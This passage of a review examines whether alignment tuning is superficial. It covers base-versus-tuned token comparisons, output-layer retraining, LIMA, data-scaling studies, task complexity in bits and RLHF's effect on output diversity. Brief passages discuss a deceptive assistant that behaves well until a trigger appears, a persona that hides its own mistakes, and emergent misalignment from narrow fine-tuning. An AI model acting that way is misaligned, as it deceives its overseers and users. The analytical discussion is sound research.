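The finding about knowledge is fairly convincing for questions like these. The small share of shifted tokens is much weaker evidence that tuning has a small effect, because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's preceding text. Suppose someone asks how to break into a house. The tuned model begins "I cannot help with that" and goes on to suggest calling a locksmith. On its own, the base model might have begun with "First" and given instructions. But after "I cannot", a refusal is by far the most natural continuation, so nearly every later token may also be the base model's top prediction. The comparison might find only one or two shifted positions in a 100-token answer, even though the tuned model refused and the base model would have complied.

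Small differences at each token also compound over a whole answer. An answer of 200 tokens would contain about 16 shifted positions on average. If the base model gave each of the chosen tokens a probability of 5%, it would choose all 16 less than once in 10²⁰ attempts, even if someone supplied all the other tokens. This exaggerates the distance between the models, since many other wordings would serve the user equally well, but it shows why a count of shifted tokens is a poor measure of how differently two models behave. Ranks can also hide changes in probability. A token counts as unshifted whether the base model gives it a probability of 40% or 99%, although ordinary sampling would choose it far more often in the second case.

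An experiment with reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, comes closer to testing the influence of a few tokens directly. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a strong reasoning model write the first few tokens of a sentence and continue until a weaker model agreed with it several times in a row, after which the weaker model finished the sentence. On four sets of hard mathematics and science problems, the combination kept 86% to 100% of the strong model's performance. The strong model was still used heavily, since the estimated computation fell by only 30% to 50%, but the result fits the idea that how a sentence opens steers what follows.

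Li and colleagues had chosen those positions after repeating the token comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and much smaller models from the same family. The mismatch between the reasoning model and ordinary base and instruction-tuned models fell to about 20% early in the response, then rose and stayed near 30%. It was concentrated at the beginnings of sentences, in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Size alone does not explain this, because a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed closely with the large one throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. Words like "wait" look stylistic but can lead a model to recheck a calculation, so it is hard to separate style from substance using a list of tokens.

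### How much a change to the output layer can capture

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, drew that line inside the network. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can acquire by restyling its tokens, without any change in how it represents the relationships between them. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer then multiplies h by a matrix W to get a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues froze everything that computes h in the base model and trained only an adjustment ΔW to the last step:

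scores = (W + ΔW) · h

The adjustment was trained to minimise the KL divergence between the adjusted base model's next-token probabilities and the tuned model's. Abilities that the base model gains from the adjustment count as superficial, and any further abilities of the tuned model count as deeper. The table shows the results for Llama 2 13B, with URIAL for comparison.

| Version | Maths problems correct | Toxicity score | Harmfulness rate | True and informative answers |
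|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.6% | 0.85 | 80% | 23% |
| Base model with URIAL | 17.7% | 0.00 | 5% | 50% |
| Base model with new output layer | 22.6% | 0.00 | 0% | 55% |
| Tuned model | 32.4% | 0.00 | 0% | 71% |

The new output layer reproduced all of the improvement in toxicity and safety. Averaged over this model and the 7-billion-parameter version, it recovered 58% of the gain on maths and 78% of the gain in truthful answers. It removed almost all of the difference between the base and tuned models over the first ten or so tokens, but less of it after that.

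One of the maths problems shows an error that the new output layer did not correct. A customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. With the new layer, the base model set out the steps correctly and in the tuned model's style, but gave the total as $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. Even when given the tuned model's working up to that digit, the base model assigned a higher probability to 8 than to 6. The two answers differed by only one token, but changing the style of the base model's output would not have corrected the error.

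The safety result implies that the base model's internal state must have contained enough information to tell when a refusal was called for, or at least some rough sign of it, because an output layer can only use information already present in h. Pretraining would then have supplied the ability to recognise such requests, while tuning connected that recognition to refusing. The change is superficial in the sense of where it sits in the network, but it still matters, since a model that helps with 80% of harmful requests is a very different product from one that helps with none.

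### Overlap in abilities and in information

Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) compared abilities more broadly in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. They used SFT on a mixture of up to 37 language tasks to make 90 instruction-tuned models, based mainly on Llama 2 and Mistral. They compared each tuned model's scores with those of its base model, which was given worked examples of the task in its prompt. The tuned models tended to do well on the same tasks as the prompted base models, and the correlation was statistically significant. On six tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests, the tuned models solved nothing that the base models could not solve from examples. Both kinds of model did worse when the parts of a problem had neutral labels, such as "Input 1" instead of "Premise".

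Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining data limits what tuned models can do, with some added influence from the tuning data. The correlation alone cannot establish a limit, since pupils' marks before and after a year of teaching are usually correlated too, even when everyone has learned a lot. The BIG-bench result is more direct evidence, but scores there were also close to those of the base model without examples, which usually performs near chance. Those tasks may have been too hard to reveal much difference between models with at most 13 billion parameters. The study also covers only SFT on conventional language tasks, so it cannot settle whether large-scale reinforcement learning adds abilities.

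The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had made a similar comparison with a much larger model. The GPT-4 base model averaged 73.7% on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0%. Scores on some individual exams changed much more. They rose from 51.7% to 63.3% on a chemistry olympiad paper and from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative section of the Graduate Record Examination, but fell from 90.9% to 84.1% on the writing section of the SAT. Some of these changes may be noise, because individual exams have few questions. OpenAI left out free-response questions because its way of collecting those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. The comparison therefore excluded the tasks on which tuning should help most, and it describes post-training as it was in 2023.

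RLHF made GPT-4's calibration noticeably worse on multiple-choice questions. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The base model came close to this. The tuned model may still retain information about its uncertainty, however. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that when the tuned GPT-4 was asked to state the probability that its answer was correct, the stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than those it gave to its answer tokens.

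Exam scores don't show what a model chooses to include in an open-ended answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, studied this with questions that have several defensible answers. They distinguish two ways in which a model can represent a range of views. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives different views when someone asks the same question repeatedly. Under Overton pluralism, one answer covers several reasonable views. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.)

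Lake and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 questions about controversial subjects. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, in 37 words on average, while the tuned model mostly presented both sides, in 412 words on average. The tuned model's answers to the same question were more alike, as other studies of RLHF had found, but each contained much of what had been spread over several base model answers, so tuning changed what someone who asks only once will read. Most of the information that the tuned model left out came from unhelpful base model answers, so tuning seems to have discarded little of value here.

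The next experiment tested whether prompting could make the base model imitate the tuned one. The most successful prompts included examples of the tuned model's answers and a summary of the answer to be matched. On one of the two sets of questions, the best of five attempts shared 33% of its distinct words with the tuned model's answer, while two answers from the tuned model shared 34% with each other on average. On the other set, the figures were 31% and 36%. The test favours the base model, because it counts only the best attempt and the summary reveals the content. It shows that the base model can write such an answer when told roughly what to include. It doesn't show whether the base model would have chosen that content itself, and tuning may mainly influence that choice.

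### Rare and high-stakes situations

All of these studies average over hundreds or thousands of fairly ordinary prompts. If two models differ on only one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of missing the difference. A company that serves millions of requests a day would encounter it hundreds of times daily. Lake and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence about how models handle diverse viewpoints in high-stakes settings.

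More prompts of the same kind would not fully solve the problem. A prompted base model and a tuned model might both explain renewable energy well, then behave quite differently when a monitoring program blocks a task they have spent hours on. URIAL's three examples include no such situation, and the post-training data may not cover it either. The weak follow-up answers that Zhao and colleagues observed are a mild warning, because the two versions had looked similar until the conversation went one step beyond the examples. Even when outputs agree, comparing them does not show whether the models produced them for the same reason, which matters most in unfamiliar cases.

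### How clean is a base model?

These comparisons assume that a base model shows what pretraining on human text produces. That was reasonable for the models that Askell and colleagues prompted in 2021, because the web then contained almost no text from chatbots. It is much less safe now. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) described OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model, but could not rule out that developers had trained the Llama and Mistral base models on other models' outputs.

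In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for pretraining, and corrected for the detectors' errors. About 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. The share was lowest, at 11.6%, on the sites most central to the web's network of links.

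These figures cover web pages before developers filter them, and an AI-edited shop description has little in common with a conversation between a user and an assistant. Nobody appears to have published a count of assistant-style dialogue in a leading model's pretraining data.

Developers also add such text on purpose. VentureBeat reports that instruction data typically enters in the second and third phases of pretraining. In a 2026 talk, *The Base Model is Dead*, Varun Singh, who leads pretraining at the American developer Arcee AI, described how SFT-style examples are moving into earlier stages. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes a method for turning ordinary documents into questions with answers, and its larger dataset has about 300 billion tokens, far more than InstructGPT's SFT used. Not every developer does this. According to AI Engineer (2026), the conference where Singh spoke, he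 gave MAI-Thinking-1 as an example of a model whose developers tried to filter other models' outputs from its pretraining data.

Two models labelled "base" may differ greatly in what they can do before tuning. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) tested eight base models on a benchmark of tool use, in which a model must write a request to another program in an exact format. Without special help from the prompt, six scored zero. The other two, both from the Qwen3.5 family, already produced requests that a program could read, which suggests that their pretraining included many examples of the format. By contrast, in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), the small Qwen3-1.7B base model produced gibberish when given a prompt in the chat format, so the tuned version evidently learned that format during tuning.

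Contamination of pretraining data with text from earlier tuned models complicates any claim that a behaviour "comes from pretraining". Suppose a base model from 2026 politely refuses a dangerous request, with no examples in its prompt. It may well have learned this in pretraining, and a comparison with its tuned version would find little change. But the refusals in its pretraining data may have come from ChatGPT, which learned them through preference fine-tuning. Attributing the behaviour to pretraining would then overlook that post-training had created it in an earlier model.

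A few developers now make it easier to separate these influences. Arcee AI has released both its ordinary base model, trained on 17 trillion tokens, and *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, a copy saved after 10 trillion tokens of the same training run. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* announcement, the earlier copy was trained on no instruction data. Researchers could give both versions the same URIAL prompt, or rank the same tuned answers under each. The difference between their results would still overstate the effect of instruction data, because the later version was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens.

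## Experiments that vary how much instruction data a model gets

Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows what changed, but not how much training data the change required. Researchers can test this by tuning the same base model on more or fewer examples, or on examples that lack something apparently essential. If tuning mainly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, a small amount of data should be enough. A small amount is enough to make a model answer like an assistant, but scores on harder tasks keep rising with more data. Researchers have disagreed about whether this refutes the superficial alignment hypothesis.

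### LIMA

Zhou and colleagues made LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment", by tuning a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, at a time when some instruction datasets had millions. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

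To evaluate LIMA, the researchers gave 300 new prompts to it and five other models, then showed crowd workers LIMA's answer beside another model's. The workers could choose one or say that neither was significantly better. The table shows the votes as reported in *MetaAI*, a critical essay from 2023.

| Rival | Preferred LIMA | Neither | Preferred the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
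| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The comparison with Alpaca 65B is the most informative, because Alpaca 65B is the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. More data did not guarantee answers that people preferred, although the two sets of examples also differed in quality. The other models in the comparison had different base models and tuning, so the votes on them are weak evidence about the effect of the amount of data. Zhou and colleagues emphasised that LIMA's answers were equivalent to or preferred over GPT-4's in 43% of cases, but most of those were ties.

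They also varied the amount of data directly, using a smaller LLaMA model and questions from Stack Exchange. ChatGPT graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Increasing the data up to 16-fold did not improve the average grade, while filtering the examples for quality raised it by half a point.

These experiments showed that a strong base model needs few examples to produce answers that people often like. They could not rule out other benefits from more data, because Zhou and colleagues ran no tests with objectively right and wrong answers. *MetaAI* called this a serious omission. One commenter replied that human judgement is often better than a benchmark, since many benchmarks are badly designed and their questions may have been in the model's training data.

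### Learning to follow instructions without being shown any

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from LIMA's data and trained base models on the answers alone. The training data then contained examples of good answers without the requests they belonged to. The researchers also trained models on a single narrow task, such as writing a poem with a given title. They then tested the models on general requests and had a language model compare the answers with those of a normally tuned model. A score of 50% would mean that the two were equally good.

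| Training data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Models trained on answers alone did nearly as well as normally tuned ones, and a further test by Hewitt and colleagues suggests why. They gave each base model an instruction and compared the probability it assigned to the right answer with the probability it assigned to an answer to a different instruction. Llama 2 7B assigned the right answer the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, slightly more often than the tuned version did. The base model could already match answers to instructions, but it assigned other kinds of text a higher probability than either answer.

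Suppose someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and a base model gives a probability of 0.90 to a list of further requests, 0.08 to the recipe and 0.02 to an unrelated answer. If training makes both answers 100 times as likely relative to the list, the recipe rises to about 0.73 and the unrelated answer to about 0.18. The training doesn't need to contain any information about which answer fits the request.

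The results for narrow tasks are more surprising. A model trained only on poems could still write a biography when asked for one. The maths-trained model answered most requests in ordinary prose, though it often ended with four hash signs and a number, as the answers in its training data did. It used the full maths format only for questions that closely resembled its training problems. The exceptions were models trained on chess games, which answered almost everything with a chess game.

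Hewitt and colleagues got Llama 2 7B to follow some instructions without further training by applying three hand-written rules to its output probabilities. The rules steadily raised the probability of ending the answer, discouraged repetition and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. With these rules the base model scored 24.4%, though many of its answers were still poor. Removing any one rule cut the score to between 10% and 16%.

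Instruction data in pretraining could explain some of these results. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, but they got similar results with OLMo, whose developers had not intentionally included such data. The experiments are good evidence that pretraining teaches much of what a model needs to follow instructions. They also show that a tuned model's behaviour on unfamiliar requests can differ from both its base model's behaviour and its tuning data. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise developers who tune a model for one task to test it as thoroughly as they would test a general chatbot.

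### Task scores keep rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that the evidence for the hypothesis came mostly from chatbot-style conversation. They tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing numbers of examples of school mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. The score P rose with the number of examples D according to a power law:

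P = a · D^(1/b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, a is about 19.5 and b about 7.7. The fitted curve gives scores of 36% with 100 examples, 48% with 1,000 and 62% with 7,500, the whole training set. A tenfold increase in data multiplies the score by about 1.35, compared with only about 1.10 for the same model on programming. The mathematics curve would reach 100% at roughly 280,000 examples, so the curves cannot continue indefinitely.

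The choice of base model mattered at least as much as the amount of data. According to the curves fitted in a second set of runs, Llama 3 70B would score 69% on mathematics after 1,000 examples, and Llama 3 8B would need about 16,000 to match it.

Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the errors in wrong answers to find out what the models learned from the extra examples. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then levelled off, while reasoning errors kept falling. This is evidence against the idea that tuning teaches only style. It doesn't show whether the models learned to reason better or to use reasoning they already had more reliably, and the researchers allow for both.

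They also tested whether tuning helps a model use new facts. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's pretraining data ended, and wrote questions that combined each event with another fact. When the prompt supplied the event, the base model answered 34% of the questions correctly, while a copy tuned on multi-step reasoning data that contained no information about the events answered 71% correctly. So tuning can greatly affect how a model uses a fact, even if nearly all of its factual knowledge comes from pretraining.

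A much larger set of experiments found less benefit from extra data. For *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tuned more than 1,000 models, mostly on samples of 1,000 examples from ten datasets. They also tried 20,000 examples with three base models, which gave no consistent gain in accuracy. LIMA's carefully chosen examples were no better than samples from Alpaca or another general dataset. The researchers also mapped the tuned models by the probabilities each model gave to benchmark text, and the models grouped by base model much more clearly than by tuning data.

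The two studies probably differ because they measured different things. Raghavendra and colleagues tested each model on the same kind of problem they had trained it on, whereas Harada and colleagues used a dozen benchmarks, most of which had little to do with any one training set. More maths examples can improve a model's maths without making it better in general. Raghavendra takes a position between the two camps in a later summary of his experiments, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*. He writes that a little SFT gives a model the style of multi-step reasoning, and that more is useful but expensive for the small gains.

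### Why votes and benchmarks disagree

In one of Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments, the choice of test determined which model did better. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy got 14.7% of new maths problems right, and the maths copy got 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the instructions from the LIMA study, it preferred the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time.

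The judge apparently rewarded answers that looked like a good chatbot's. The maths copy had learned a terse format of short questions and calculations, whereas the LIMA copy wrote friendly explanations that often led to the wrong number. A benchmark checks only the number. The judge did, however, prefer the more accurate model, by 57% to 20%, on questions that required several steps of reasoning.

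A benchmark's scoring program may mark a correct answer wrong if it isn't where the program expects it, and some of the improvement from the first 100 examples probably came from models learning to put answers in the right place. A maths benchmark also doesn't measure whether a model is considerate or admits to being unsure. Benchmarks are better than votes for testing whether a model can solve a problem, but worse for finding out what users like. LIMA's supporters and critics were partly arguing about the results of different measurements.

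### Measuring adaptation in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task, as a common measure for the dispute. They define a task by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring the answers. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks have a short program only if that program can use a pretrained model's weights.

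The researchers looked for short programs in three ways:

- **Data.** The program contains compressed training examples. It unpacks them, tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
- **Parameters.** The program contains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers trained in advance, and adds it to the model.
- **Prompts.** The program contains worked examples, sometimes with a description of the task as in URIAL, and places them before each question.

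The model itself compresses the text in these programs. A token to which it gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so a token of probability 1/2 takes one bit and a token of probability 1/1,024 takes ten. Examples to which the model already gives high probability therefore add little to a program's length.

The length of a program includes its script and contents, but not standard software libraries or the work of finding the program. An adapter can be tiny even if training it took hundreds of thousands of examples, so a short program can still take a lot of work to develop.

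The measured lengths are only upper bounds on a task's complexity. If a 151-kilobyte program scores 78%, the shortest program with that score is at most 151 kilobytes. It may be far shorter, and in general no amount of searching can rule that out. The bounds from adapters look especially loose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues mostly counted 16 bits for each adapter weight, but *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured only about two bits of storage per weight in one model, though the true capacity may be higher.

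*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports using reinforcement learning to train an adapter with just 13 parameters (26 bytes). This raised the score of an instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Training the same number of parameters with SFT raised it to 83%. The model scored 88% before this training under a different test set-up, so some of the gain may have come from better formatting.

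### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, all taken from the end of the main pretraining stage. On their own, these base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 545-byte (4,358-bit) program, most of which was the script, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 151-kilobyte program raised it to 78.4%, and much longer programs did little better.

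A 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score on English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow simple rules such as using only lowercase letters, all three models reached their best scores with programs slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes.

Prompts generally worked best for the shortest programs, training examples for medium-length ones and adapters for the longest. Retraining only the output layer, the method Chen and colleagues had used to define superficial knowledge, did not produce short programs or high scores on mathematics. Their finding that mathematics requires deeper changes therefore does not show that it requires a lot of added information.

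The researchers then repeated the measurements at different points in training. Olmo 3 7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K with random weights and 67.6% with pretrained weights, though the higher score required a program of about 625 kilobytes. The pretrained Olmo model needed about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on IFEval, and the pretrained SmolLM3's GSM8K score didn't level off until the program reached 6.2 gigabytes. With post-trained weights, making programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best GSM8K score from 58.4% to 82.8%.

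The 6.2-gigabyte figure overstates how much information SmolLM3 needed. It is about the size of a copy of the model's 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program probably just contained a retrained model. In principle, a program could contain the training examples instead and repeat the training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed maths examples at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes.

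Two other features of the comparison may exaggerate the effect of post-training. The post-training data for both models included training material for the GSM8K and IFEval tests. The pretrained checkpoints also came from before midtraining, so the measured improvement includes the effect of midtraining. SmolLM3's midtraining used 3.2 trillion tokens, compared with 37.5 billion for post-training, and could account for a good part of its improvement.

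### Reachable, and cheap to reach

If these results are broadly right, the two camps were describing different parts of one curve, which plots a model's score against the information added to it. LIMA studied the steep beginning, where a small amount of data turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Raghavendra and colleagues studied the later part, where scores keep rising but each further gain takes more data. Pretraining makes a high score possible, and post-training lets a user of the finished model reach it with only a short prompt.

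Whether a score is "reachable" here depends on how long the program can be. A long enough program can reach any achievable score from any weights, even random ones, because it can contain an entire trained model. Pretraining Olmo 3 7B made a score of 67.6% reachable with a program smaller than a megabyte.

The framework also leaves part of the original hypothesis untested. To measure what share of the information comes from pretraining, researchers would need to know how long a program must be to do the task without any model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues had no good way to estimate that. They also did not specify how small a change must be to count as superficial.

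We also can't tell from the length of a training program whether it brings out an existing ability or adds a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether training makes behaviour the model can already reach more likely or expands the range of behaviour it can reach. SFT can do either, since good examples may teach a model something it would not have produced on its own.

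A short program can also change a network deeply. *Represented but misread* (2026) found partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because post-training left the models' internal representations of a text largely intact. But it changed how the models used them to answer questions about the text. This change involved weights in the early layers and affected the quality of the models' judgements as well as the format of their answers.

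### A few bits can decide a disposition

The reconciliation works fairly well for abilities, where a higher score is better and the question is how much information it takes to reach one. But for dispositions, a small amount of information can decide between very different conduct. Choosing one of 1,024 equally likely personas takes only ten bits, however much the personas differ. Suppose a base model can simulate both an assistant that reports its own mistakes and one that hides them. The prompt describing the first doesn't have to be longer than the prompt describing the second. Both changes would count as superficial if measured by length, but users would have good reason to care which one the developer made.

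LIMA provides some evidence that a small amount of data can change a model's behaviour. The model was originally trained without any conversations of more than one exchange, and it gave bad replies on 15 of 42 turns in test conversations. After Zhou and colleagues retrained it with 30 example conversations added, it gave bad replies on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

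Thirteen of the original 1,000 examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a harmful request. If they were as long as the average example the researchers wrote, and the model compressed them to two bits per token, they would take up little more than a kilobyte. LIMA responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended a drug. Zhou and colleagues did not compare LIMA with a model trained without the 13 examples, so it is unclear how much of its caution came from those examples.

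Small datasets can also have effects that are hard to predict from their subject matter. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models tuned on narrow medical, financial or sports data. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, 27% to 35% of their answers met the study's criterion for misalignment. Such a broad change may require little information from the training data.

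*MetaAI* argues that a small set of good examples cannot rule out bad dispositions, because a deceptive assistant that behaves well until some trigger appears would produce the same examples. The argument is sound, but it also applies to large datasets unless they include the trigger, and it doesn't establish how likely training is to favour the deceptive assistant. A commenter pointed out that the superficial alignment hypothesis was never a claim about eliminating every bad response.

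Task complexity has a similar weakness. The score is an average over inputs, so two programs of the same length could have almost the same score and still behave very differently in a rare situation that neither the examples nor the test covered.

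## Experiments that isolate preference training

Most of the experiments with instruction data varied SFT. To learn what preference fine-tuning adds, researchers can start from one model and change only the preference data, the reward or the training algorithm. The results suggest that preference training usually has modest effects on benchmark scores but can change how a model tends to behave, even on prompts very different from those used in training. The size of the change depends largely on whether the reward favours one kind of behaviour over another, and widely used preference datasets often do so only weakly.

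### Early signs of transfer

Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT followed instructions of kinds scarce in its tuning data. More than 96% of that data was in English, but the model could write a short story when asked for one in French, and it could answer questions about code. GPT-3 could do both with careful prompting, so tuning mainly changed what the model tended to do. The evidence was a few examples rather than a measurement, and InstructGPT sometimes replied in English to requests in other languages. The examples also don't isolate preference training, because InstructGPT went through SFT first. Hewitt and colleagues' models learned to follow general instructions from SFT on poems alone, so SFT might well have been enough to produce this behaviour in InstructGPT.

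Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to isolating the preference stage in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They first trained each base model to behave as if a fixed prompt came before every request, then applied RLHF. They used no human-written example answers, and considered the first step much more like prompting than like SFT.

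RLHF lowered the scores of small models on seven standard benchmarks, which the researchers called an alignment tax. Models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters beat their base models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and roughly matched them when it did. This pattern fits elicitation, since worked examples seem to have helped the base models in much the same way as RLHF. RLHF on ordinary conversations also made models that had already been fine-tuned on code better at programming, presumably because they became better at following instructions.

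Changing the preference data had a clearer effect on dispositions. Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both. The two aims conflicted so strongly that reward models trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other.

### SFT, best-of-n and RLHF from one base model

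Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-16 and RLHF versions of LLaMA 7B on two tasks, summarisation and instruction following. For summarisation, they trained the SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and fitted a reward model to about 64,000 comparisons. The best-of-16 and RLHF versions both started from the SFT model and used this reward model. For instruction following, they used models that another team had trained in a very similar way.

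"Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity" tested each version of its models on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The summarisation models had to summarise news articles as well as Reddit posts. The instruction-following models were tested on AlpacaEval, which combines requests from several public datasets, and on Sequential Instructions, a harder set in which each request has several related steps. For example, one request is to explain a theory in physics simply, then give three of its uses, then describe its relationship to scaling laws. GPT-4 judged whether each output was better than a reference answer.

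On summarisation, best-of-16 did best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, for both Reddit posts and news. All three did worse on news by similar amounts, so RLHF's advantage over SFT stayed about the same. On instruction following, RLHF did best on every test set. Performance fell by about the same amount for all three on AlpacaEval, but it fell much less for RLHF than for SFT on Sequential Instructions.

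Since all the versions had the same pretraining, the results show that preference training can affect performance on unfamiliar inputs. They don't show that RLHF works better than SFT given equal data and training, because the RLHF models had SFT plus extra comparisons and training. The news results also call for some caution because of a small check with human raters on 25 articles. GPT-4 rated the RLHF summaries above the references 24% of the time and the SFT summaries above them 8% of the time, while the human raters preferred each kind of summary to the references 30% of the time.

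### Where variety is lost

RLHF made the summaries much less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 summaries of each post differed in wording, meaning and logic. Contradictions between summaries raise the logic score. They then made the same measurements on sets containing one summary from each of many posts. The table gives the scores for the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the largest in a parallel experiment with the OPT family.

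| Measure of variety | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Logic | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

After RLHF, this model gave nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post, but its summaries of different posts were as varied as before. LLaMA 7B also lost a little variety across posts, which the researchers took as evidence that RLHF can pull a model towards one style whatever the input. Its logic scores barely changed on either test. Initial experiments on the instruction-following task found no meaningful differences, possibly because the measures suit short texts.

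Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalty weights from 0.01 to 1 and found that stronger penalties made the summaries less varied and generally worse. In theory, a stronger penalty should preserve variety, and nobody has explained why it didn't.

This comparison starts from the SFT model, so it leaves out any variety that SFT had already removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured variety at every stage for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Two versions, Think and Instruct, went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but with different data. A third, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in variety of meaning at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

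| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

DPO seems to reduce variety only slightly in the first row but considerably in the second. The SFT data probably explains much of this difference. Think was trained on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models, which left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model and used answers from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. How much of the loss comes from preference training therefore depends on the training that came before it.

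RL-Zero shows that reinforcement learning does not always make answers uniform. Its rewards did not cover story writing, and its stories kept nearly all of the base model's variety. However, a judge preferred them to the base model's stories only about half the time. Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the variety in their stories, and the judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time.

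Some of the lost variety is a loss of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, about 38% of the reduction remained on a set of short programming problems. On a test of following exact formatting rules, 83% remained, so most of that loss was in the variety of correct answers. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that SFT and reward-based tuning affect variety in next-token predictions differently from variety in whole outputs. Two studies may therefore attribute the loss to different stages partly because they measure different kinds of variety.

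### Which stage sets a model's expressed values

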